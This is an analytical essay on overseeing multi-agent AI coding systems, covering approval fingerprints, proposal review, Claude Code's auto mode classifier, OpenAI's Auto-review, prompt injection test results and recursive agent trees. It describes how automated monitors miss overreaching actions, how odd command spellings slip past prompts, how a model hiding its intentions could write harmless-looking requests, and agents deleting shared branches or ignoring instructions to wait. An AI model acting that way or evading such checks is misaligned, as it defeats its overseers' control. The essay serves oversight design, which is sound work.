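The engineer approves a specific change to a specific version of a file. If the proposed change or the file is altered before the commit, she has not approved what is about to happen. Security engineers call this kind of problem a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

The committer can close most of this gap by tying each approval to a fingerprint of the proposal, the version of the target, and an expiry time. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the proposal's full text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Just before acting, the committer recomputes the fingerprint and rereads the target's version. If both match and the approval hasn't expired, it commits and marks the approval as used. Otherwise it does nothing, and the proposal goes back for revision.

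Terraform, a widely used tool from HashiCorp, has worked along these lines for years. An engineer describes the servers and networks she wants, and Terraform compares the description with its records of what exists and writes a plan. She can save the plan, read it, and apply it later. HashiCorp's documentation says that applying a saved plan performs "exactly these actions".

A reply on the company's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains how a plan lapses. Every snapshot of Terraform's records has a lineage, which identifies the series of snapshots it belongs to, and a serial number that rises with each new snapshot. A saved plan contains both values, and Terraform refuses to apply it unless both match those of the latest snapshot. A saved plan also works only with the configuration (the written description of the system) that produced it, according to an error message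 posted by Satish B (2026) in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file) while terraform apply*.

Terraform's check for stale plans covers the whole set of records, however small the change. If the firm kept all 40 services in one set and saved a plan for each, applying the first plan would make the other 39 stale. A committer could avoid this by tying each approval to one target and the things it relies on, so that the approval would stay valid after unrelated changes.

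The check also compares the plan with Terraform's records, which can differ from the real system if someone has changed a server by hand. According to IBM's support note *New Feature*, Terraform has reported such outside changes during planning since version 0.15.4, and earlier versions updated the records to match without reporting the changes. A change made by hand after planning won't alter the serial number, so a committer should read the live target directly.

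The design also has to handle commits that fail partway through. In *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user reports that a plan stopped with an error during execution and that Terraform then treated it as stale. This is inconvenient but sensible, since some of the planned changes may already have been made. The next proposal has to start from the state the failed commit left.

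When an approval lapses, the reviewer will want to know what has changed. Terraform can't compare two plans directly, so a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests exporting the old plan and a fresh one as text and comparing the files. A harness built for proposals could show that comparison automatically, so that the reviewer reads only the changed lines.

Code review provides a second precedent. On GitHub, a team can require that an approval be dismissed when someone pushes new changes to the code under review. Otherwise, a programmer could get approval for a harmless edit and then add a harmful one under the same approval. The drawback is that reviewers may have to review the code repeatedly.

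### AgentClick

*AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a working system that covers part of this design. The system adds a review screen to agents that normally run in a terminal, where reasoning, tool logs and proposed actions appear in one stream of text. When the agent reaches a consequential step, it submits a proposal to a small server and waits. The server shows the proposal in a web browser, where the user can approve it, edit it, delete parts of it or ask for a rewrite. The server then returns the result to the agent, which continues.

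AgentClick has a different screen for each kind of proposal. A plan appears as one card per step, and the user can reorder, edit or remove cards before anything runs. A code change appears with the command, an explanation, the files affected and the edits in context, and the user can approve some edits and send others back. If the user gives a reason for a correction, AgentClick saves it in a file that the agent uses in later sessions. Editing is a good use of the reviewer's time because an edited paragraph gives the agent far more information than a rejection.

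Zhuang and colleagues demonstrate AgentClick in three walkthroughs. In the first, Claude Code planned the training of an image-recognition model. The terminal had offered only a choice between two software frameworks, whereas AgentClick showed every step through to the final evaluation. The user added conditions about saving intermediate versions and keeping the processors busy, and the agent followed both. In the second, a user asked for a lighter tone in an email, and the agent applied that preference to the next email without being asked again. In the third, a user reviewed, edited and approved an email on a phone while the agent ran on a remote server.

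The paper presents these as illustrations, not a controlled user study. They show that the features work at least once, but they don't measure whether people catch more mistakes or review faster with AgentClick than in a terminal.

AgentClick also leaves the power to act with the agent. It connects to an agent through text files of instructions, which tell the agent when to submit a proposal and how to handle the answer. That makes it easy to add to existing products, because nobody has to change the agent's code. But whether the agent waits for an answer depends on the model following these instructions, and Zhong and colleagues found that models sometimes ignore written instructions. In the phone walkthrough, the agent itself sent the email once it received approval. The paper describes no separate committer and no check that the sent message matches the approved one.

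### One proposal from draft to commit

In the full design, the invoicing agent again searches the code for the old library, finds nothing, and returns a proposal with an empty change. The harness attaches a list of the 640 files the search covered. The validator finds nothing wrong with the proposal's form.

The critic finds the old library under invoicing in a log of the libraries that each running service loads. It attaches the log as an objection, and the proposal goes back to the agent. The agent looks for what loads the library, finds the configuration file outside the folder it had searched, and drafts the proposal shown in the table. It tries the change in a private copy, where all 212 tests pass.

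The merge program passes the proposal up through the finance team's package to the root's, along with the conflict between the deletion and invoicing's undo steps. The engineer postpones the deletion because she wants to be able to roll back every service for the first month. She then opens the invoicing proposal and rejects it with the message "Test some foreign-currency invoices first, and don't restart during the month-end run." She learned from the proposal that the test was missing. She already knew about the month-end run, which starts at 21:00 on the last day of the month, but the agent didn't have that information.

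The agent regenerates 50 past foreign-currency invoices in its private copy. Two totals come out a cent too high because the new library rounds differently. The agent adds a line setting the rounding rule to the change, reruns the test, finds no differences, and moves the restart to the following morning. The engineer approves this version.

That evening a colleague changes the mail server's address in the same configuration file, which becomes version 88. In the morning the committer detects that the approval was for version 87 and makes no change. If the approved change had been a complete new file, committing it would have restored the old mail address, and the invoices would not have been delivered. The agent redrafts the change against version 88. The engineer sees that only the starting version differs and approves it. The committer then edits the file, restarts the service and records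 version 89.

Changing two lines took four drafts, two approvals and one rejection. The log mattered most, and the critic had it only because someone had thought to provide it. A critic that only reread the first draft would have seen a completed search with a clear result.

### When a subtask has to act in order to learn

Agents often discover things by acting. The invoicing agent couldn't have found the rounding problem by reading code; it had to run the new library on real invoices. An agent that can only write proposals would seem unable to do that.

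The usual approach is to let the agent act freely in an isolated environment with a copy of the code, a temporary database and simulated versions of outside services. The agent can break any of these without affecting anyone. Afterwards, the harness discards the environment and keeps the results as evidence. Lumer and colleagues' harness and the YoloFS file system both take a similar approach.

An agent can learn from a copy of a system only where the copy matches the original. A test database may lack the unusual records that cause problems in the live one. A simulated payment provider accepts whatever its programmer expected the real one to accept. Some faults appear only under real customer load. Copying also takes time and money, and personal data may not be allowed outside the live system.

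When testing on a copy isn't enough, the agent can propose an experiment. It might ask to send 1% of invoices through the new version for an hour, switching back automatically if errors rise. The experiment goes through the same review as any other change, but much less depends on it, which fits Drexler's call for limited stakes and small steps. The agent then uses the result in its main proposal. An investigation that needs dozens of these experiments would bring back the stream of requests that proposals were supposed to avoid, so the design suits work in which the agent can learn most of what it needs without live experiments.

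If the payroll agent's work depends on an invoicing change that is still waiting for approval, the agent can continue in a copy that includes the change. But if the engineer then rejects the invoicing proposal, the payroll proposal lapses too, because it depends on that change.

### When a proposal has already decided

A subagent that returns a single option has in effect made the choice, because the engineer can accept or refuse it but can't choose an alternative she doesn't know about. This is level 4 of the automation scale, whereas level 3 would give her a few options to choose from. If she has 41 proposals to review and each looks reasonable, she will probably accept most of them, which leaves the outcome to the subagents.

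Leaving something out decides matters even more quietly, as the original invoicing agent did when it chose where to search.

Asking for alternatives is part of the remedy. The "alternatives rejected" field adds little work, but the same agent writes it and may fill it with weak options that make the one it proposes look good. Having separate agents draft independently is closer to what Drexler proposes, but three drafts for each service would mean 120 drafts for the library task, and someone would have to compare them. Copies of the same model with the same information may also produce three versions of one idea, so the extra work is best justified when the drafters differ in their models, instructions or sources.

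Omissions are harder to detect, because an agent can report only those it knows about. The harness can sometimes catch others by comparing its record of every file the agent opened with a list of every file the running service uses. A line such as "searched 640 of the 643 files this service uses" would have exposed the gap in the first invoicing draft without relying on the agent's judgement. This works only where a complete list exists, and nobody can list everything that an agent researching a legal question or a supplier's reputation ought to have read.

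For a routine settings change with a tested rollback, one option and a list of what the agent didn't check are probably enough. Deleting the library deserves more options because it affects every service at once. Independent drafters might suggest deleting it now, deleting it after a month in which no service loads it, or blocking access to it for ten minutes on a quiet morning to see which services fail. The ten-minute test would have revealed the invoicing problem even if every agent had missed the configuration file.

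## The case for automated reviewers with people handling exceptions

Proposals spare the engineer in the library task most of the 1,200 requests, but she still has to judge 41 proposals, and her firm first has to build a validator, a merge program and a committer. Automated review requires less work from both her and the firm. The agents can still act, as they can under per-action approval, but a second model reviews their requests. It allows routine actions, blocks those that look dangerous, and sends a person only the cases it can't settle.

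The main argument for this design is that a model can scrutinize the last of 1,200 requests as closely as the first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which the company's automated reviewer blocked dangerous commands at the same rate however long a session had run. Such a reviewer can also check all 49 agents at once.

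People may then have few cases left to handle. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's use of its coding agent Codex. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automated reviewer examined the other 720 and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three reached a person. At that rate, 1,200 actions would produce less than one question for a person. The library task would probably produce more, because 80 of its actions change live services.

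Defenders compare an automated reviewer with what people actually do, which is often to approve requests by habit or switch the prompts off, rather than with an engineer who reads every request carefully. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python". If people leave an automated reviewer on, it may prevent more damage, even with its flaws, than a better reviewer they disable.

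### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode, an automated reviewer for Claude Code, in March 2026. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sorts an agent's actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | What happens | In the library task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools that can't change anything, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow | They run without review | The invoicing agent searches the code |
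| 2 | Edits to files in the project folder | They run without review, because version control lets the user inspect them later | It edits its private copy of the service |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and starting a subagent | A classifier decides | It runs a deployment command |

The classifier is a language model whose only job is to block or allow an action. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python program, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier.

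The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, a second stage takes the same text, reasons through the case in writing, and makes the final decision. Most actions need only the first stage, which reduces the computation needed.

Anthropic limits what the classifier reads. In the March design, it received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. An agent can write a persuasive case for a bad action, such as "the user already approved this", and a reviewer that reads it may accept it. Prompt injections enter through tool results, so a classifier that never reads those results is harder to hijack. If a file tells the agent to post the firm's passwords to a website, the classifier can block the action without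 reading the file, because nothing the user said calls for posting passwords.

The restriction hides information the classifier sometimes needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. But when Anthropic let the classifier see the agent's messages and the tool results, it got worse at judging overreaching actions. Anthropic also tried keeping the restriction and removing the user's messages too, which produced the fewest misses but made the classifier block things the user had plainly asked for.

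The classifier compares the action with a list of blocking rules (more than twenty in March), a few exceptions, and the user's request. It has to judge a command's real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script. This partly solves the problem of approving a bare command such as "python3 setup.py". A script that was already in the project is harder to judge because the classifier doesn't receive file contents.

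Anything the agent decides for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block that because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the refusal. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs at that point because nobody was there to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such runs now continue without the blocked action. A few false alarms no longer end a long job, but an unattended agent can also keep trying after repeated blocks.

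Anthropic has changed other parts of the design since March. The classifier now also reads the project's standing instructions. Before a command that could discard work, it also reads a report on whether any work is unsaved. If Anthropic's servers review an action and return no verdict, Claude Code denies it. Other changes loosen the rules. The March version blocked an agent from sending changes straight to the main branch of a shared project, but the current one allows it unless the content breaks another rule. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same for most of its Claude apps.

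### Whose authority a subagent carries

A classifier that judges actions against the user's request can fail inside a subagent, because there the parent agent wrote the request. Suppose the engineer tells the root agent, "Move all 40 services off the old library, but don't release anything until I've seen the test results." The root starts the finance team's agent with the instruction "Move these five services off the old library and release them," which omits the engineer's condition. That instruction takes the place of the user's message in the finance agent's session. A classifier that reads only this session won't flag the release, because it matches the instruction.

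Anthropic therefore has the classifier review the task before the subagent starts, while it can still see the engineer's own words. The classifier can then tell that the release was the root's idea and block the subagent from starting.

Anthropic describes this check for a single handoff. If the same check is repeated at each level, it weakens with depth. When the finance agent starts the invoicing agent, the classifier compares the new task with the root's instruction, not the engineer's. If the first check misses an expansion of the task, the expanded task becomes the standard for the second. A harness could prevent this by attaching the engineer's original message, unedited, to every task in the tree and checking each handoff against it.

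Fixed rules constrain subagents more reliably than instructions given in conversation. Claude Code checks a subagent's actions in the same order and against the same rules as its parent's, and ignores any looser permission setting in the subagent's own definition. If the engineer writes a rule that denies deployments, it applies at every level. Anthropic warns that the classifier can lose a boundary stated only in conversation, even within one session, when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

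While a tree of agents is running, the classifier also reviews the messages that agents send one another. By default, it blocks an agent from launching another that has neither human approval nor a sandbox, since a blocked agent could otherwise start an unsupervised one to do the same thing.

When an agent in Claude Code's Code Mode writes a program that calls tools, the classifier reviews the program once, before it runs, and doesn't review the calls inside it. In the library task, one verdict could therefore cover a loop of 40 deployments. Rules that deny an action or force a prompt still apply to the individual calls, though the agent can write some commands in forms the rules don't match. Cloudflare's mode of the same name intercepts each call.

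When a subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because a document it read halfway through may have hijacked it. The current version also reviews the final report. If the classifier finds a problem, the parent agent still receives the report, with a security warning at the top, because the actions have already happened and discarding the report could throw away useful work. The parent agent, rather than a person, then decides what to do next. A warning about the invoicing agent would reach the engineer only if the finance agent and then the root passed it on, and both condense what they receive. The harness should store the warning in the trace and attach it to whatever the engineer finally reads.

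None of these checks would catch the faulty search of the invoicing code, because it involved no dangerous action and Claude Code's own requests to the classifier now leave out searches and file reads. The first chance to stop the failure comes when the root tries to delete the library from the package store. The default rules block an agent from deleting a stored resource that it didn't create and the user didn't name. If the engineer asked only to move the services, the classifier should block the deletion, and she might hear about it. If her first message also said to delete the library from the package store, the classifier would probably treat the deletion as authorized, and invoicing would stop.

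### What the tests found

In March, Anthropic published results on three sets of actions. The figures show what the second stage of the classifier gains and loses.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overreached what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
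| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

At 0.4%, the library task's 1,200 actions would produce about 5 false blocks. This assumes that the firm's work resembles that of Anthropic's employees and that the 10,000 calls were a similar mix of easy and difficult ones. Anthropic doesn't say whether those calls included actions that the first two tiers let through. If they didn't, the rate applies only to actions that reach the classifier. With 240 of those, the estimate falls to about one.

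It also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is doubtful in a task that repeats the same steps 40 times. If nobody has told the classifier that the firm's package store is trustworthy, it may block the same harmless command in every service. According to Anthropic's documentation, missing information of this kind is the usual cause of repeated blocks.

The 17% matters more for safety. It is about nine of the 52 actions, and even if the 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. They weren't random, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. At a rate of 17%, if the agents in the library task attempted ten overreaching actions, one or two would probably run.

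In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Wang, Li and Tian's point about unexpressed preferences applies here. Auto mode treats silence as refusal, but the classifier still has to determine what the user's words authorize. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

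A firm could instead send everything the first stage flags to a person. In the library task, the engineer would then get about 100 requests, nearly all of them false alarms, instead of 5 false blocks. She would see more of the dangerous actions, but she might well approve them among so many harmless ones.

Later attacks on auto mode gave mixed evidence. The classifier missed 12% of attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In tests by another firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's automated reviewer. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09% and 19.03%. Because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without help, their perfect score is little evidence of how well auto mode works. OpenAI's reviewer made a larger visible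 difference, cutting successful attacks by more than two-thirds. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, a reviewer for Codex that uses different evidence. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as a second Codex agent that reads the results of tool calls as well as the calls themselves. Codex agents work in a sandbox, and the reviewer examines only their requests to leave it.

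| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Actions outside the first two tiers | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What it reads | User's messages and most tool calls | User's messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the agent's visible updates |
| What else it can learn | Facts the software supplies, such as unsaved work | Whatever a read-only check can find, though it seldom runs one |
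| When it stops the agent | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| How a user overrides it | By approving the blocked action | By approving one retry, which the reviewer checks again |

Auto-review could find out where "job abc123" came from. It could also, in principle, read the empty search result behind the invoicing report before approving the deletion. But it also reads the agent's own account of what it is doing and the text in which an attacker would hide instructions. The Trajectory Labs figures don't show which approach is better, because the models differed so much in how well they resisted attacks.

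Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching ones. That denial rate is higher than auto mode's 83%, but Anthropic tested auto mode on cases from real sessions, which may be harder. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

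### Objections and replies

Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the products. Anthropic chose the actions, labeled them, and drew the harmless ones from its own employees, who may give clearer instructions than most users. It also commissioned the Trajectory Labs test and worked with Apollo on the other. But Anthropic did publish the 17% and called it "the honest number". OpenAI has published Auto-review's code and policy, so outsiders can test them. A firm can also have its own engineers check a random sample of approved actions, since any harmful actions the reviewer missed will be among those it approved.

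The reviewer may also share the agent's mistakes. Auto mode's classifier is a Claude model that judges other Claude models, and the two may misread an instruction in the same way. Trębacz and colleagues reply that the main agent is trained to finish the task, which makes a refusal an obstacle to get past, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier also keeps the agent's reasoning from influencing the classifier's.

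These measures help more when an agent exceeds its authority than when the agent and its reviewer lack the same information. Auto mode's classifier usually has less information than the agent it checks, whereas the critic in the proposal design had a log that the invoicing agent lacked. Anthropic's later additions, such as the report on unsaved work and facts about whether a code repository is public, begin to give the classifier independent evidence.

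Users also see little of the rules as they work. When auto mode blocks something, the notice usually names a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", and gives no written explanation. Anthropic provides a command that prints every rule in full and another that shows the rules after a user's own changes. But the rules are prose that a model interprets, so an engineer who has read them still can't be sure how the model will apply them. Managers may also have less control than they expect, because a developer can add an exception that overrides one of the organization's ordinary blocking rules. To prevent that, the organization has to use an unconditional rule or one that the software enforces before the classifier runs.

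Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Critics can take this as an admission that the classifier isn't good enough where it matters most. Defenders can answer that these changes are the exceptions the design reserves for people. Claude Code lets a user require a prompt for chosen commands even in auto mode. If the engineer does this for every live settings change, every live release and the deletion, she gets the same 81 requests that sandboxes and standing rules left her with under per-action approval. The classifier helps with the other actions, where it can catch a leaked password or a command aimed at the wrong server even if nobody wrote a rule for it. But Claude Code decides when to show the required prompt by matching the command's text, so an unusual spelling of the same command can avoid it.

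An automated reviewer can also decide how many people should look at a change. According to the Japanese technology site @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, the team that builds Claude Code has a classifier rate the risk of each proposed code change. Low-risk changes, such as new wording or documentation, need no human approval once the automated checks pass. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest need two. A second classifier can require human review even when the rating doesn't. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by over 40%. The team also relies on automated tests, a separate security review and gradual releases, so these results can't be attributed to the ratings alone.

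## How the way work is divided determines what can be inspected

Engineers and automated reviewers can judge only what the harness shows them, and what it can show depends on who divided the work and when. If a developer wrote the steps of the library task in advance, the engineer can read them before anything runs. But when every agent decides for itself what to delegate, no complete plan exists until the last agent has started.

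### Six ways to divide a task

In a fixed chain, a developer sets the steps and their order, and a model carries out each one. The library task might become "search, edit, test, propose", repeated for each service. A router adds one choice by a model, which classifies the task and sends it down one of several prepared paths. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) calls this "classify-and-act".

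An orchestrator is an agent that starts a few workers, reads what they return, and then decides what to assign next. A planner writes the whole list of subtasks before executors begin on them. A model can also write its plan as a program that starts the agents, and ordinary software then runs the program. Under free recursion, every agent may divide its own part of the work in any of these ways.

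| Pattern | Who draws the task tree | Readable before the run | Readable during the run | Readable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | The developer | Every step | The step each service has reached | Each step's input and output |
| Router | The developer draws the paths and a model picks one | Every possible path | The path the model picked | The choice, and each step's input and output |
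| Orchestrator with workers | One agent, turn by turn | The task and the workers' standing instructions | Each assignment as the agent makes it | The orchestrator's transcript and the workers' reports |
| Planner with executors | One agent, mostly at the start | The list of subtasks | Progress, and changes to the list | The plan beside the results |
| Model-written script | One agent, in code | The program | The status of each agent | The program and whatever results it kept |
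| Free recursion | Every agent | The first task and the limits on the tree | The part of the tree that exists so far | The whole tree, if the harness stored it |

These are upper limits on what a harness could show, and many show less. The patterns near the top are easier to inspect but adapt less. A fixed chain that searches only the code folder would miss the invoicing service's configuration file on every run, but an engineer who read the chain's four steps might notice the gap.

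Plans can also change after someone has read them. *RECAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that lists all its subtasks, carries out the first, and then revises the rest in light of the result. This makes sense when conditions change, but the revised list may differ from the one an engineer approved. A harness could let the approval lapse for any subtask that has changed, as the committer does for an altered proposal.

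Moving the plan into a program lets the engineer read more in advance, but the parent agent sees less while the work is going on. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, Claude normally decides turn by turn which subagent to start, and every result enters its context. In a workflow, a script holds the loops and the intermediate results, so Claude's context receives only the final answer.

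### How a recursive language model works

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, give free recursion a precise form. Models get worse at using a text as it grows longer, even when it fits in their context, so this method keeps the text outside the context:

1. The software stores the user's entire input as a variable in a programming session. The root model receives only a short description of it, such as its length and opening words.
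2. The root writes code that searches the input or cuts it into pieces.
3. The code can call a model on any piece, inside a loop if necessary, and store the answers in more variables.
4. The software runs the code and shows the root a short extract of whatever it printed.
5. The root writes more code, and the cycle repeats until it stores a final answer, which the software returns to the user.

At depth 1, the calls in step 3 go to an ordinary language model. At greater depths, each call can start another recursive language model with its own session and its own code. For the library task, the root might write:

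```
findings = []
for service in services:
    findings.append(ask_model("Does this service load the old library?",
                              files[service]))
in_use = [f for f in findings if f != "no"]
print(len(in_use))
```

This program runs 40 queries and prints one number. If the answer about invoicing is a mistaken "no", the line that builds "in_use" drops it, so the root never reads it. In the original task tree, the finance team's agent at least received the words "library not in use" and could have questioned them.

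### From model calls to whole agents

Lumer and colleagues replace the bare model call with a full agent that can read and write files, run commands and search the web. The parent agent first inspects the input to see how much work there is. For up to five items, it starts the subagents directly through tool calls. For more, it writes a script to start them, to avoid model providers' limits on the number of tool calls in one turn.

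Each subagent receives its item, some relevant excerpts and a format for the answer. The parent later reads only the merged records.

Giving subagents tools changes what needs approval. *RLM Implementations vs llm-do*, a developer's comparison of two small recursive programs with another tool, argues that code which only reads data and computes an answer needs no approval because it has no side effects. This is true only if the code runs in a sandbox that prevents side effects, and the comparison notes that one of the two programs lets model-written code open files and load other software. Subagents that can run commands need a real sandbox, and anything they do outside it needs read-only credentials or an approval step.

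### What recursion gains, and when it makes things worse

Lumer and colleagues tested their recursive harness on 199 questions from Oolong-Synthetic, a benchmark that requires a model to combine information from across a document. The documents ranged from 1,000 to 4 million tokens (words or parts of words). With GPT-5 as the model, the recursive harness scored 81.36% and the coding agent Codex scored 71.75% (95% interval for the gain: 4.2 to 14.8 points). A recursive language model without the extra tools scored 64.38%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5, the recursive harness scored 89.77%.

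The comparison has some weaknesses. Lumer and colleagues took the scores for Codex and the recursive language model from another paper. At four of the five longest document lengths, their harness scored below Codex's overall average with GPT-5, and they had no Codex scores for individual lengths. They also report in one place that every run started subagents and in another that a few parents answered directly. They didn't vary the depth, so their results are stronger evidence for giving each item its own agent than for deep trees.

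Zhang, Kraska and Khattab did vary the recursion depth. The table gives scores out of 100. In the GPT-5 rows, the smaller GPT-5-mini handled the calls below the root. Qwen3-Coder is an open model from Alibaba.

| Task and root model | No sub-calls | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing pairs of entries, GPT-5 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Questions about a codebase, GPT-5 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
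| Questions about a codebase, Qwen3-Coder | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Recursion helped most on the task of comparing pairs of entries, where the work grows with the square of the number of entries. GPT-5 scored only 0.1 on that task when it received the text directly. Qwen3-Coder did best on the code questions without sub-calls. The paper attributes its lower scores with sub-calls to frequent syntax errors, which can occur at each added level of recursion.

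How a task is divided also affects how well the system performs. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose parts depend on one another, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive language model, and 65.6% as a recursive language model with hints about how to break problems down. Without the hints, recursion cut its score from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. With them, it scored higher in both subjects than it had alone. A person who reads and corrects the division before the run may therefore improve the result as well as the oversight, though the experiment tested general hints, not corrections to particular plans.

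Recursion also raised the average score of a 2026 model. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on eight sets of long tasks. The model averaged 46.1 as a recursive language model, 36.5 in a similar setup without sub-calls, and 30.5 when it received the text directly. An older and weaker model, Qwen3-30B, did worse with recursion, scoring 15.3, 16.1 and 22.6 in the same three conditions.

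The researchers then trained Qwen3.8-27B on artificial tasks that rewarded good ways of dividing work. Its average rose to 58.5, and it delegated work in 97% of runs, up from 43%. If other developers train their models this way, more of the work will happen below the root, where an engineer is less likely to see it.

Telling a model to recurse without training it to do so can make it perform worse. In another test, the trained model had to solve four tasks in a row, each of which unlocked the next. It completed all four in 55.2% of attempts. When a hint told it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, that rate fell to 47.2%, but after training on that method it rose to 77.5%. Hints had helped GPT-5.2, but those described how to break a problem down, while this one described a way of working that the model had not yet practiced. The tasks also differed, so the two experiments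 don't establish when a hint will help.

### What gets lost between levels

recursive-flow, a Python library for building recursive agents, comes with an example that shows how little a parent receives. A root agent searches a long document for a secret code and divides the text among three subagents. One of them starts two more. The root gets back three short strings: "not found", "decoy, no code" and "candidate code 84721". If the last is wrong, the root can't tell which of the agents below made the mistake or what text it had read.

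Lumer and colleagues' parent agent has the same blind spot. Developers isolate subagents to keep the parent's context short. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends them for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results and logs the user won't need again. In the library task, the engineer later needed the search results, but nobody knew that when the search ran.

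Information is also lost on the way down. Anthropic warns, without giving measurements, that each round of summarizing loses detail, which can include instructions of the form "don't do X". In the library task, the root could lose the engineer's condition about test results this way before it writes any assignments.

RECAP keeps every level of the task in one conversation to avoid such losses. After each subtask, the software repeats the parent's remaining plan so that the goal stays close to the current step. With GPT-4o in a simulated kitchen, the paper reports gains of 32% on recipes without waiting times and 29% on recipes with them. The method changes several things at once and the model is old, so these figures don't isolate the effect of handoffs in current systems. With a shared conversation, an engineer has one transcript to follow instead of 49, but the system loses the speed of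 running agents in parallel.

A program can lose information too. Anthropic's sample workflow starts one agent per file to look for missing login checks. An agent that fails returns an empty value, and the script's last line removes empty values from the findings. The final list therefore doesn't show whether the agents checked all 100 files or only 97. The merge program in the proposal design avoids this by listing missing reports.

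### Limits on depth, number and spending

The simplest way to keep a tree of agents readable is to limit its size. OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents, sets a default maximum depth of 5 and allows each agent 5 active children, according to its documentation page *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. It withholds the tools for starting other agents from those at the maximum depth, so the limit doesn't depend on an agent following an instruction. Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents* reports that Claude Code introduced nested subagents in June 2026, also with a limit of five levels.

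Modest limits on depth and children per agent can still permit a huge tree. With five children per agent and five levels, 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents could exist at once if no other limit applied. A cap on the total is therefore more useful. Anthropic's workflows stop at 1,000 agents per run and by default run no more than 16 at a time. Claude Code shows a warning when a run schedules more than 25 agents or is on track to use more than 1.5 million tokens, but the warning doesn't pause the run. The library task, with 48 subagents, would trigger this warning.

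Spending also needs a cap, because a single run can cost far more than the average. In one of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's tests at depth 2, GPT-5's cost averaged $1.10 per question with a standard deviation of $3.25, so a few runs must have cost many times the average.

These limits don't make reports more truthful, and an empty search can go unnoticed in a tree of ten agents as easily as in a tree of a thousand. Reducing the tree's depth helps more directly because it removes a summary between the engineer and the evidence. In the library task, the root could start all 40 service-level agents itself and have a program merge their results, which would make the eight team-level agents and their summaries unnecessary.

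### Reading the script before it runs

A model-written script gives an engineer something definite to approve. Before a workflow starts, Claude Code can show the planned phases and let her read the script or open it in an editor. A loop over 40 services takes only a few lines, and from them she can see whether a second agent checks each finding, whether the script drops failed agents, and whether it includes a release step.

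A reviewer who reads the script that assigns work to agents can't see what each agent will do with its assignment. The script might contain the instruction "find every use of the old library", which looks complete but leaves the agent to choose which folders to search. The reviewer could ask for the script to list the folders so that she can check them.

A user's settings determine whether she gets to read a workflow's script. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts her before every run unless she has turned off the prompt for that workflow. In auto mode, it prompts her only before the first workflow she ever launches, and it skips that prompt too if she has turned on the setting that plans a workflow for every substantial task. If she has bypassed permissions, it never prompts her.

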